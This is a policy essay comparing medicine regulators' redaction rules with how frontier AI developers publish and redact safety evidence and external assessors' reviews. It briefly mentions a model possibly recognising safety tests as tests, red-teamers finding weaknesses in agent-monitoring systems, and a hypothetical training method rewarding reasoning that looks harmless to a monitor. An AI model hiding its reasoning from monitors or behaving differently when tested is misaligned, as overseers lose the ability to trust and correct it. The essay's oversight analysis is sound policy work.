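The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes its staff's reviews of new drugs after approval, often in great detail, but generally treats companies' study reports as confidential. In January 2018 its commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, announced a pilot to publish parts of these reports for up to nine recently approved drugs. Participation was voluntary, and the rules were less strict than EMA's because companies could simply black out personal details and did not have to publish full listings of patient narratives.

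Only one company, Janssen, took part in the FDA's voluntary pilot, with its prostate cancer drug Erleada. The FDA ended the pilot in March 2020. In EMA's first year, every company supplied its documents, because EMA would publish them whether or not the company wanted it to. Voluntary publication spares a regulator disputes and lawsuits, but a company gains little by publishing first while its competitors publish nothing.

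In 2025 the FDA began publishing complete response letters, which list the problems with an application that it has decided not to approve in its current form. It had usually kept these letters confidential, so investors and patients depended on the company's account. In a 2015 *BMJ* paper, Peter Lurie and other FDA staff compared 61 letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases mentioned only 14% of the FDA's points, and in 11 cases the company had issued no press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated patients, and only one of the matching press releases mentioned this.

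In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 of these letters, mostly about drugs it later approved. In September it added 89 more, including some about pending or withdrawn applications, and promised to publish new letters soon after sending them. Before publishing a letter, it removes trade secrets, confidential commercial information and personal data.

An FDA letter takes minutes to read and gives the agency's reasons in its own words, when the company has the most reason to play them down. It also costs far less to redact than a dossier of thousands of pages. But it contains little data, so readers cannot check whether the FDA was right without the trial reports. They can get those from a regulator only if the company also applied somewhere that publishes them, such as the EU or Canada.

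## How AI developers' safety evidence is published and redacted now

Frontier AI developers, unlike drug companies, do not need authorisation before they sell their products, so no regulator has a dossier to publish. Developers write up their own safety evidence, post it on their websites and mostly decide what to leave out. Recent laws limit this freedom a little, and some developers have signed contracts that let outsiders read evidence the public does not see.

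### What developers publish

Developers publish three main kinds of document. A safety framework is a general plan that sets out which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for and which safeguards it will add if it finds them. At least eight companies had published one by February 2025, according to *Updates*, the publications list of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the tests done on it. A risk report gives the company's evidence-based argument about how dangerous its models are with its safeguards in place, and can cover models the company uses only internally.

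Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misaligned models (those that pursue goals their developers did not intend), automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. It also discloses some unflattering facts. One, described in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, is that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not cover the company's contractors for eleven months, until April 2026.

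Anthropic could have withheld this, so the report is some evidence that the company does not redact everything embarrassing. But readers know only about the problems Anthropic chose to include.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *SB 53*, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework. ZwillGen, a law firm, explains that every covered developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model. A system card can serve as this report. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and state whether outside evaluators took part.

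A developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe and justify the redactions in the published version, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Nobody outside the company reviews the redactions before publication, and the developer does not have to send the state the full text. The requirement to keep the unredacted text for five years therefore matters mainly if the attorney general, who enforces the law, opens an investigation. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That ban might cover a redaction that distorts the meaning of the surrounding text, but a reader who sees only the redacted version would rarely notice the distortion.

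According to Goodwin (2025), another law firm, developers must separately report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The office can share a report with other parts of government, but must first consider the risks to the developer's trade secrets and to cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The public cannot obtain these reports under California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish annual summaries without company names.

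New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 but thought it too vague, and the legislature then amended it to match California's law more closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that the amendments replaced much of the original text with California's. Developers can therefore expect to redact on much the same grounds in both states, without anyone's prior approval, and to publish the same version in each. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, which could at least ask about a redaction.

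Illinois's SB 315 is the first law in any US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor presumably has to read the unredacted framework to check whether the company follows it, so at least one outsider would know what was redacted. But the auditor checks compliance and doesn't decide what the public may read, so an audit could find a company fully compliant even if its published framework is heavily redacted.

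### The European Union

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale accidents or help with weapons. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to comply. Signing it is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must show in some other way that they meet the Act's requirements.

Under the code's chapter on safety and security, a developer sends the European Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it puts the model on the market. The AI Office receives the full report, except for anything that national security law requires the developer to remove. The public gets at most a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary may leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken the developer's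 safeguards if published.

The AI Office can therefore compare the summary with the full report, which no California official can routinely do. But under the code, the office does not have to approve what the developer leaves out, and the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets. Regulation 1049/2001, the public-access law applied in the drug cases, also covers documents the Commission holds, and its exception for commercial interests applies to them too.

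### Text that could help an attacker

The American and European rules both distinguish commercial secrets from information that could make an attack easier. Unlike releasing a commercial secret, which harms the company, releasing a method for getting past a safeguard may harm anyone. A developer can therefore have a good reason to redact a passage that has no commercial value.

Reports on tests of developers' own defences can contain passages that are dangerous to publish, because a precise account of a weakness the company has not yet fixed would help anyone who wanted to exploit it. In March 2026 METR reported that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported similar results at OpenAI.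 *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of that report for security specialists, notes that the unredacted version covers some weaknesses in safeguards that the public version omits.

This reason for secrecy is often temporary, because a company can usually describe a weakness once it has fixed it, as Anthropic did with the gap in its biological weapons filters. Other information, such as detailed instructions a model gave for making a weapon, stays dangerous indefinitely.

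Companies can also easily overuse security as a reason for redaction, because a serious weakness is both useful to attackers and embarrassing to the company. Outsiders cannot tell which concern led the company to redact a passage unless someone they trust has read it.

However, giving more people the full text creates a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents in August 2026. Attackers had stolen a key that gave access to public models, and later searched METR's publicly accessible systems for weaknesses. METR believes they did not reach any sensitive information, but an assessor that holds several developers' secrets is an obvious target.

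### What external assessors may publish

External assessors' contracts with the developer limit how much they can tell the public. OpenAI has let outside organisations test early versions of its models since GPT-4. When METR published its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, it removed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning and some context about an interim report. Sato, a METR staff member, wrote that none of these redactions affected METR's conclusions. Sato thought it reasonable for OpenAI to review such a report before publication, because METR did not intend the report as formal oversight.

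For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report.

In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR staff access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares these staff to the examiners that banking supervisors station inside banks. The company said it does not publish everything because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

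Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasises that Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which it describes in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, so publication may depend on how long an assessor will wait.

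In both arrangements, the company whose product is being examined also decides what is confidential. An assessor can object, but cannot appeal to a regulator or court unless the contract allows this. Unlike the public, the assessor has read the redacted text and may be able to explain how much it matters.

### Five redactions in one report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) describes one case of redaction. In February 2026, Anthropic gave METR the unredacted draft of a report on its model Claude Opus 4.6. In the report, Anthropic assessed whether the model might sabotage work in ways that could later lead to a catastrophe, for example by hiding flaws in code or weakening safety research. Anthropic planned to remove five passages from the public version and marked each with a footnote giving the reason, which was "intellectual property protection" for four and "public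 safety reasons" for the fifth.

METR assessed the redactions on four points:

- their general nature and scope
- whether it agreed with the reasons Anthropic gave in public
- whether they struck a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency
- whether the hidden text was material to any of METR's disagreements with the report

METR found that publishing any of the five passages would harm Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it thought Anthropic could release some information from one of them with little harm. One of the four passages labelled "intellectual property" contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. METR also thought the label on the fifth should mention operational security as well as public safety.

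The mislabelling might matter under a law like SB 53, which protects trade secrets but has no general category for commercially sensitive information. Readers could not have spotted the error themselves.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible, and wrote that the redacted text had not influenced its conclusions much. METR (2025) had found the redactions in Anthropic's first report of this kind justified on balance.

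Anthropic could have vetoed the March review. It used its control over the text only once, to have METR reword a point that revealed too much about how Opus 4.6's training differed from its predecessor's. The possibility of a veto could have made METR more cautious, but the review's criticisms suggest otherwise. For example, METR objects that Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out dangerous abilities, and that the model may have recognised some of the safety tests as tests.

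### Evidence left out without a mark

A developer can also leave information out of a report instead of redacting it. During the March review, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions from METR, and some of its answers contained information that was not in the report. For instance, it told METR that an automated scan for training tasks that might reward power-seeking had failed to run on 4% of the tasks. METR did not assess whether leaving out such information was appropriate.

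The problem was greater in Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research, which METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined in May. METR had no marked redactions to assess, but Anthropic's report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including internal tests and the full results of the same staff survey. The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it.

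Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed the model met this threshold. Five had at first given answers suggesting it might, and Anthropic had asked them to clarify. Anthropic then told METR privately that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR concluded that the published statement was inaccurate and expected Anthropic to correct it.

A review limited to redactions would have missed this error, since the report contained none. METR found the error only because it could ask about the evidence behind a published sentence.

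### The November 2026 assessment

On 5 November 2026 METR published its findings on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It had seen data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models and forecasts for a future one, and had interviewed staff. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's main result, which was that capabilities were advancing at roughly twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

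Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the report, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on the redacted information. The report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss, but METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what had been removed.

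The redactions therefore had a much larger effect than in METR's earlier reviews of Anthropic's reports:

| Review | What METR could see | Anthropic's power over the review | What Anthropic removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026, sabotage | Unredacted report and answers to questions | Redaction and veto | One point, which METR reworded |
| May 2026, automated research | Report and non-public supporting material | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
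| October 2026, misalignment | Internal version of the report only | Redaction and veto | Nothing |
| November 2026, speed of research | Extensive internal data and staff interviews | Redaction of any non-public information | Most of the most informative evidence |

The October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), came out after Anthropic had announced the new terms but was done under the old ones. The table suggests that deeper access leads to more redaction, probably because an assessor that sees more secrets has more to leave out. Removing the veto was still a gain, but it did not make the evidence public.

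The missing evidence matters for judging Anthropic's public statements. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version of the same report. It put its central estimate just under two and considered this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97.

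The public version included a true statement but left out the doubts that came with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models in use in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Anthropic described its November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is partly commercial, since a company does not want to help its rivals catch up. It may also concern safety, because faster progress elsewhere could leave less time to make the technology safe. Either motive would lead to the same redactions, so an outsider cannot tell how much each contributed. A company could also use the safety argument to justify hiding almost any useful detail about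 training.

METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, so other researchers might interpret it differently if they could see it, as happened with the Tamiflu trials. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as necessary for getting the report at all. He also suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena would give legislators the full evidence without requiring the company to publish it.

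## Which of the medicines rules would work for AI evidence

Under EMA's rules, Anthropic would have had to explain what harm it expected from publishing each passage of evidence it removed from METR's November assessment. No regulator has applied such rules to an AI developer, so we can only infer their likely effects from the medicines record and the few published reviews of AI redactions.

### A definition based on harm

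Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's assessment. If it had also been required to show commercial harm, as drug companies are, it could still have hidden an unpublished training technique, but it would have struggled to hide the results of a staff survey, because competitors could hardly use them.

The definition would also need to cover information that could harm other people if published, because a weakness in a safeguard may have no commercial value. SB 53 already allows redaction on this ground, but leaves the developer to judge whether it applies.

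It is harder to say whether helping a rival counts as harm. EMA wants drug companies to learn from each other's trials. The same reasoning applies to safety methods, since a developer that copies a better way of monitoring its models makes them safer. It applies less well to training methods, which could help a rival build a more dangerous model sooner. Some techniques do both, so a reviewer would often have to decide which effect matters more.

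### Reasons for each passage

EMA would reject the short reasons Anthropic gave for its redactions in February 2026, such as "intellectual property protection", under code 04 (insufficient justification). EMA's rules would require a developer to tell the reviewer what is new in the redacted passage, who could use it and how.

The workload would be small. EMA's first-year figures average about 24,000 pages and eight commercial redaction requests per procedure, and a risk report is far shorter. The reviewer could also publish more than EMA does by giving the category of each accepted redaction and the number of requests rejected under each code. Readers could then see whether a company mostly tries to hide information that is already public or information they need to know.

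Another EMA requirement might matter even more. Drug companies must declare that the published reports are the same as the assessed ones apart from the redactions. If Anthropic had made such a declaration about its August report, it would have had to mark where the public version omitted doubts about the "factor of 2" statement that were in the private version.

### An outside body that decides

Developers now decide for themselves what counts as secret, so this rule would change the most. Choosing a body to decide instead is difficult. METR knows the material best, but it works inside the companies with their permission, and a developer that disliked its decisions could end the arrangement. A government office would have legal power, but it would need staff who can tell a real training secret from common practice. EMA's task is easier because its own experts have just assessed the same dossier.

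The EU has created part of what such a body would need. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a general-purpose model. The Commission can demand access to the source code and the model's weights, the numbers that encode what the model has learned, and can tell the developer to switch off logs that would record what the evaluators do. When choosing experts, it must consider any contracts they have had with the developer over at least the previous 12 months, which would count against METR. But the experts must keep what they learn confidential, so appointing them makes the evaluation more independent but not more public.

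### A list settled in advance

Developers could adopt a list of things that are never confidential without waiting for a law. The HMA/EMA guidance can go through a drug dossier section by section because every dossier follows the same template. Risk reports have no common template, so a list for AI would have to name kinds of information. It might include:

- results of tests for dangerous abilities, with the company's own threshold for each
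- how many people answered a survey or reviewed a model, and whether any of them changed their answers
- safety checks that failed to run, and how much they missed
- the company's estimate of each risk, including its doubts

In 2026, METR learned facts of the last three kinds from Anthropic that were missing from the public reports. The list would have required Anthropic to publish them.

The drawback of a list is that a company might stop running tests if it had to publish the results. Drug companies cannot stop, because regulators require the trials, but they can write less down, as a Janssen official advised them to do, according to Pink Sheet. AI developers have more freedom than that, so a list would work best alongside a requirement to run certain tests.

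### Publishing the undisputed text

If a drug company goes to court to keep a few lines redacted, EMA publishes everything else. This rule would change little in developers' own reports, which they already publish with redactions. It would matter for outside assessors' reports, because OpenAI can ask its assessors to delay publication. Under EMA's rule, OpenAI could black out the disputed passages but could not hold back the rest.

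The reviewer should also mark which passages are in dispute, which EMA does not do. Readers would then know that someone who has read the text thinks it should be public, and the developer would have a reason to settle.

### Fixed deadlines

EMA's review can take 84 days, which is a large part of the time that a model stays current. AI reviews are already slow. METR (2026) did not publish its opinion on the automated-research section of Anthropic's February report until 8 May. It issued an original and an updated version, and the updated version covered changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public report. A deadline would require developers to make such changes by a set date. Since risk reports are short, a reviewer could probably decide on the redactions in two or three weeks.

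Each redaction should also have its own deadline. EMA already lets companies redact results that could unblind a running trial, but they must restore the results once the trial no longer needs to be blinded. Similarly, an AI developer could redact the description of an unfixed weakness in a safeguard and publish it after fixing the weakness. For commercial secrets, the developer could name the event that will end the secrecy, as Emily O'Reilly suggested for drugs, or justify the redaction again after a year.

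### Four redactions in an invented risk report

Suppose a developer asks an outside reviewer, who uses EMA's five codes, to accept four redactions in a report on a new model.

| Passage | Company's reason | Decision under EMA's codes |
|---|---|---|
| The model scored 58% on a test of laboratory work with viruses; the company's alarm level is 50% | Rivals could compare their own models | Rejected (03, public interest) |
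| A paragraph on the training method | Publication would give competitors an advantage | Partly accepted after a question from the reviewer |
| A way of getting past the filter for questions about biological weapons | Rivals could copy the filter | Rejected (05, irrelevant justification) |
| Six employees reviewed the model before release | The number reveals the size of the safety team | Rejected (03, public interest) |

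Without the test score, readers cannot judge the company's conclusion that the risk is low, because they do not know that the model exceeded the alarm level. If the company had already published the score in its system card, the reviewer would use code 01. The test questions can stay hidden, since publishing them would let later models train on the answers.

The paragraph on training has three parts. The first describes how human raters scored the model's answers, which is common practice, so the reviewer rejects that redaction under code 02. The second describes how the company also rewarded the model for written reasoning that looked harmless to a monitor. Readers need to know this because the reasoning may no longer show what the model is doing, so code 03 applies. The third gives the mixture of training data and the order in which the company used it. The company's first reason for redacting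 these details is too vague, but the reviewer accepts the redaction because the company then explains that it found this recipe through months of unpublished experiments and that a rival could copy it in a week.

The codes give the wrong result for the filter passage. Under EMA's rules it would be published, because the company's reason for redacting it does not fit. That is fair when a drug company is harmed by its own poor explanation, but publishing this passage could contribute to deaths from a biological weapon. The reviewer must therefore be able to redact a dangerous passage even if the company argues badly, much as EMA redacted parts of PTC's report that PTC had refused to mark. The codes also need another outcome, "accepted until fixed". The published version should still disclose that the filter has a weakness, how serious it is and when the company expects to fix it.

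The number of reviewers might reveal something about the safety team, but it also helps readers judge how much weight to give the review. METR could publicly criticise Anthropic for relying on a survey of 16 employees only because the number was not secret. The company can leave out the reviewers' names.

### Where AI differs from medicines

A drug company must submit its evidence if it wants to sell its product, but an AI developer can refuse a request from an international scientific panel, such as the one the United Nations created in 2025. If the panel insisted on EMA's publication rules, it might receive very little, just as only one company joined the FDA's voluntary pilot. It would probably learn more by accepting some evidence in confidence and publishing its own conclusions, although outsiders could not then check them. The European Commission is in a stronger position because it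 can fine developers of general-purpose models.

The courts in the drug cases relied partly on data exclusivity. AI developers have no such protection, and a rival that reads about a training method can start using it the same day. That is a good reason to protect training methods but not to hide test results, because nobody can get a new model authorised by submitting another company's safety tests.

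Some AI details are dangerous as well as valuable, so the drug rules' way of weighing interests does not fit them. In the drug cases, the public interest could only favour release, but it may favour keeping a method for defeating a safeguard secret.

Delays matter more for AI evidence than for medicines because developers replace their models within months. By the end of a four-year case like PTC's, the evidence would describe a model that hardly anyone still used, so a developer could win in practice just by suing. But the short life of a model weakens the developer's claim to confidentiality, since competitors gain less from old training details. Old reports would still let researchers check whether a company's past predictions came true.

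Hiding company names, as California will do in its summaries of AI incidents, does not work well either. If there are only five developers, a reader who guesses has at least a 0.20 chance of being right, more than twice the 0.09 threshold that EMA advises for trial participants. With the eight companies that had published safety frameworks by February 2025, the risk would be 0.125. It would take 12 similar companies to get below the threshold, and any distinctive detail about the incident would shrink the group. The threshold protects people's privacy and has no legal force for companies. Still, with so few developers, an official cannot reliably promise one of them anonymity in return for evidence.

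### The debate over an "FDA for AI"

The published debate is mostly about whether a government should approve AI models before release, as the FDA approves drugs. At a congressional hearing in 2023, Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor, called for an "FDA-like regulatory regime for AI". In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) argues that the United States should vet its most powerful AI models before release, as it does cars, medicines and nuclear technology. Sexton objects that vetting of AI models is voluntary and that the government's $15 million testing centre is too small to do it systematically. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more cautious. It recommends serious consideration of an approval system, but lists several steps that governments should take before applying one to frontier models.

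The White House considered the idea in May 2026. SmarterX reports that Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared a planned order to FDA drug testing. The industry objected, and within days the administration was preparing a version that did not require government approval. The order issued in June sets up a voluntary process and may not be interpreted as a licensing regime, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank.

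*White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, calls the FDA model "suboptimal, because AI models are not drugs" and questions whether risk assessment can work the same way. The Cato Institute fears that officials would use approval to punish companies they dislike, a particular danger for a product that creates speech. Another Cato article calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but also criticises current US practice because the industry has no clear public standard for what makes a model safe or dangerous.

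The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* describes a rival proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a body like FINRA, which the brokerage industry funds and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. Companies would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Such a body could also rule on redactions, but its independence would be questionable if developers paid for it.

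In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run tests and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. For drugs, this depends on regulators being able to identify the product, usually a molecule, and the companies that make it, and to see that tests are taking place. It also depends on regulators knowing roughly which harms to look for, such as liver damage, and being able to estimate from large samples how often these occur.

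The two researchers find that approval fits frontier AI poorly in four ways. The regulated product is hard to define, the harms are deeply uncertain, risks may spread from one place to another, and many actors share the work of building and using a model. They do not conclude that approval is impossible, and they think better testing methods and experience with other kinds of regulation could solve some of the problems.

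Most of these objections concern the power to block a product. A government could require publication and review redactions without that power, so the objections mostly don't apply to EMA's redaction rules. But EMA gets a complete dossier because it can block a product. Carpenter and Ezell note that the need for approval gives companies a reason to test more than they otherwise would, and to behave well, since their future products will need approval too. An AI regulator that couldn't block products would need fines or some other penalty to get comparable evidence.

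Uncertainty about harms is a reason to publish more of the text. Readers of a drug trial can often recalculate the rate of a side effect from a table, but an AI risk report covers events that may never have happened, so its readers need the reasoning as well as the numbers.

### Asking the AI Office for its documents

One of the medicines rules, Regulation 1049/2001, already applies to AI. It covers the documents of the EU's AI Office, including the model reports that developers send it, because the office is part of the European Commission. People already make requests about the office's work. In *AI Act presentation* (2025), a published exchange, the Commission released slides that the AI Office had presented to members of the European Parliament.

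A developer's model report would be much harder to get. The Commission might claim that a general presumption of confidentiality covers it. In the PTC case, the EU General Court looked mainly at whether special rules restricted access to the file and whether the procedure was ongoing. The court also pointed to the EU's chemicals law, which does not restrict the use of documents in an authorisation file and so creates no such presumption.

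The AI Act's confidentiality article, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 78*, requires authorities to protect trade secrets, source code, inspections and public security. It lists kinds of information but does not limit access to the file to particular people. On the PTC reasoning, that is not enough for a presumption of confidentiality, so the AI Office would have to examine the report and redact it. The Commission could reasonably reply that its supervision is always ongoing, because the AI Office never authorises a model, whereas a drug's procedure ends when the company gets its authorisation.

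A presumption is much more likely once the Commission opens a case that could lead to a fine. The July 2026 regulation on these cases gives only the accused developer access to the file. It has been in force since 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Complete documents go only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who may use them only for the case. These limits resemble the competition rules that the Court of Justice accepted as grounds for a presumption.

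The European Commission has also written its own list of presumptions into the access rules it adopted in December 2024. The list includes procedures under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on online platforms, "and comparable administrative procedures". It does not name the AI Act, but the Commission could treat AI cases as comparable. The list covers authorisation proceedings only while they are ongoing, but sets no such limit for the digital cases. A requester can overcome the presumption only by proving an overriding public interest.

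Privacy International's *How New EU Access to Documents Rules Can Reduce Transparency* objects that when the Commission adopted the list, no court had recognised a presumption for the DSA, although an internal note described the list as codifying existing case law. EU Law Analysis (2025) considers general presumptions legally problematic under Regulation 1049/2001 itself. The environmental law group ClientEarth has taken the Commission to the General Court over the new rules.

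The closest precedent for an AI risk report is a dispute over access to a report by the social network X. The DSA requires large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. The Commission received X's first report in September 2023, and a journalist requested it two weeks later. The Commission refused, at first because of X's commercial interests and later also because it had opened an investigation. X meanwhile published a redacted version, but the redactions left the journalist dissatisfied.

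In the European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2026), issued on 7 May, Teresa Anjinho called the Commission's use of a presumption maladministration. The Commission had argued that the report belonged to its case file, that release would deprive X of its right to redact, and that it would have to decide what was sensitive if X did not reply. It also called the wish to check X's compliance a private interest. Anjinho answered that institutions must always make their own assessment, because otherwise no document written by an outside company could ever be released. She found a growing public interest in information about such risks, partly because AI tools are developing fast. The Commission did not follow her recommendation.

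Her argument only partly applies to AI. She relied heavily on the fact that platforms must publish their risk reports, so X could not expect everything in them to stay secret. The EU's code of practice for AI requires developers to publish at most a summary, so an AI developer can more plausibly claim that it sent its report in confidence. But the Commission must assess each document whether or not the law requires publication.

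The Commission will probably invoke a presumption of confidentiality, and a requester who challenges it in court may wait years for a ruling. The AI Office could choose not to apply one, and a developer could not insist on it, because the Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2020 that institutions may use such presumptions but don't have to. The office would consult the developer, and if it decided to release text over the developer's objection, it would have to wait ten working days to give the developer time to go to court.

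The office could not use this route to share a dangerous passage with one trusted researcher, because the Commission must make any document it releases available to everyone. It could refuse to release such a passage under the public security exception, which applies regardless of any public interest in disclosure. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises the AI Act for not properly distinguishing public from confidential disclosure, and argues that Article 78 permits "defensive opacity".

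Article 78 also requires authorities to delete the data they collect once they no longer need it. EMA could release Tamiflu reports in 2011 because it had kept them for years. The AI Office may have deleted the report on an old model by the time a researcher asks for it.
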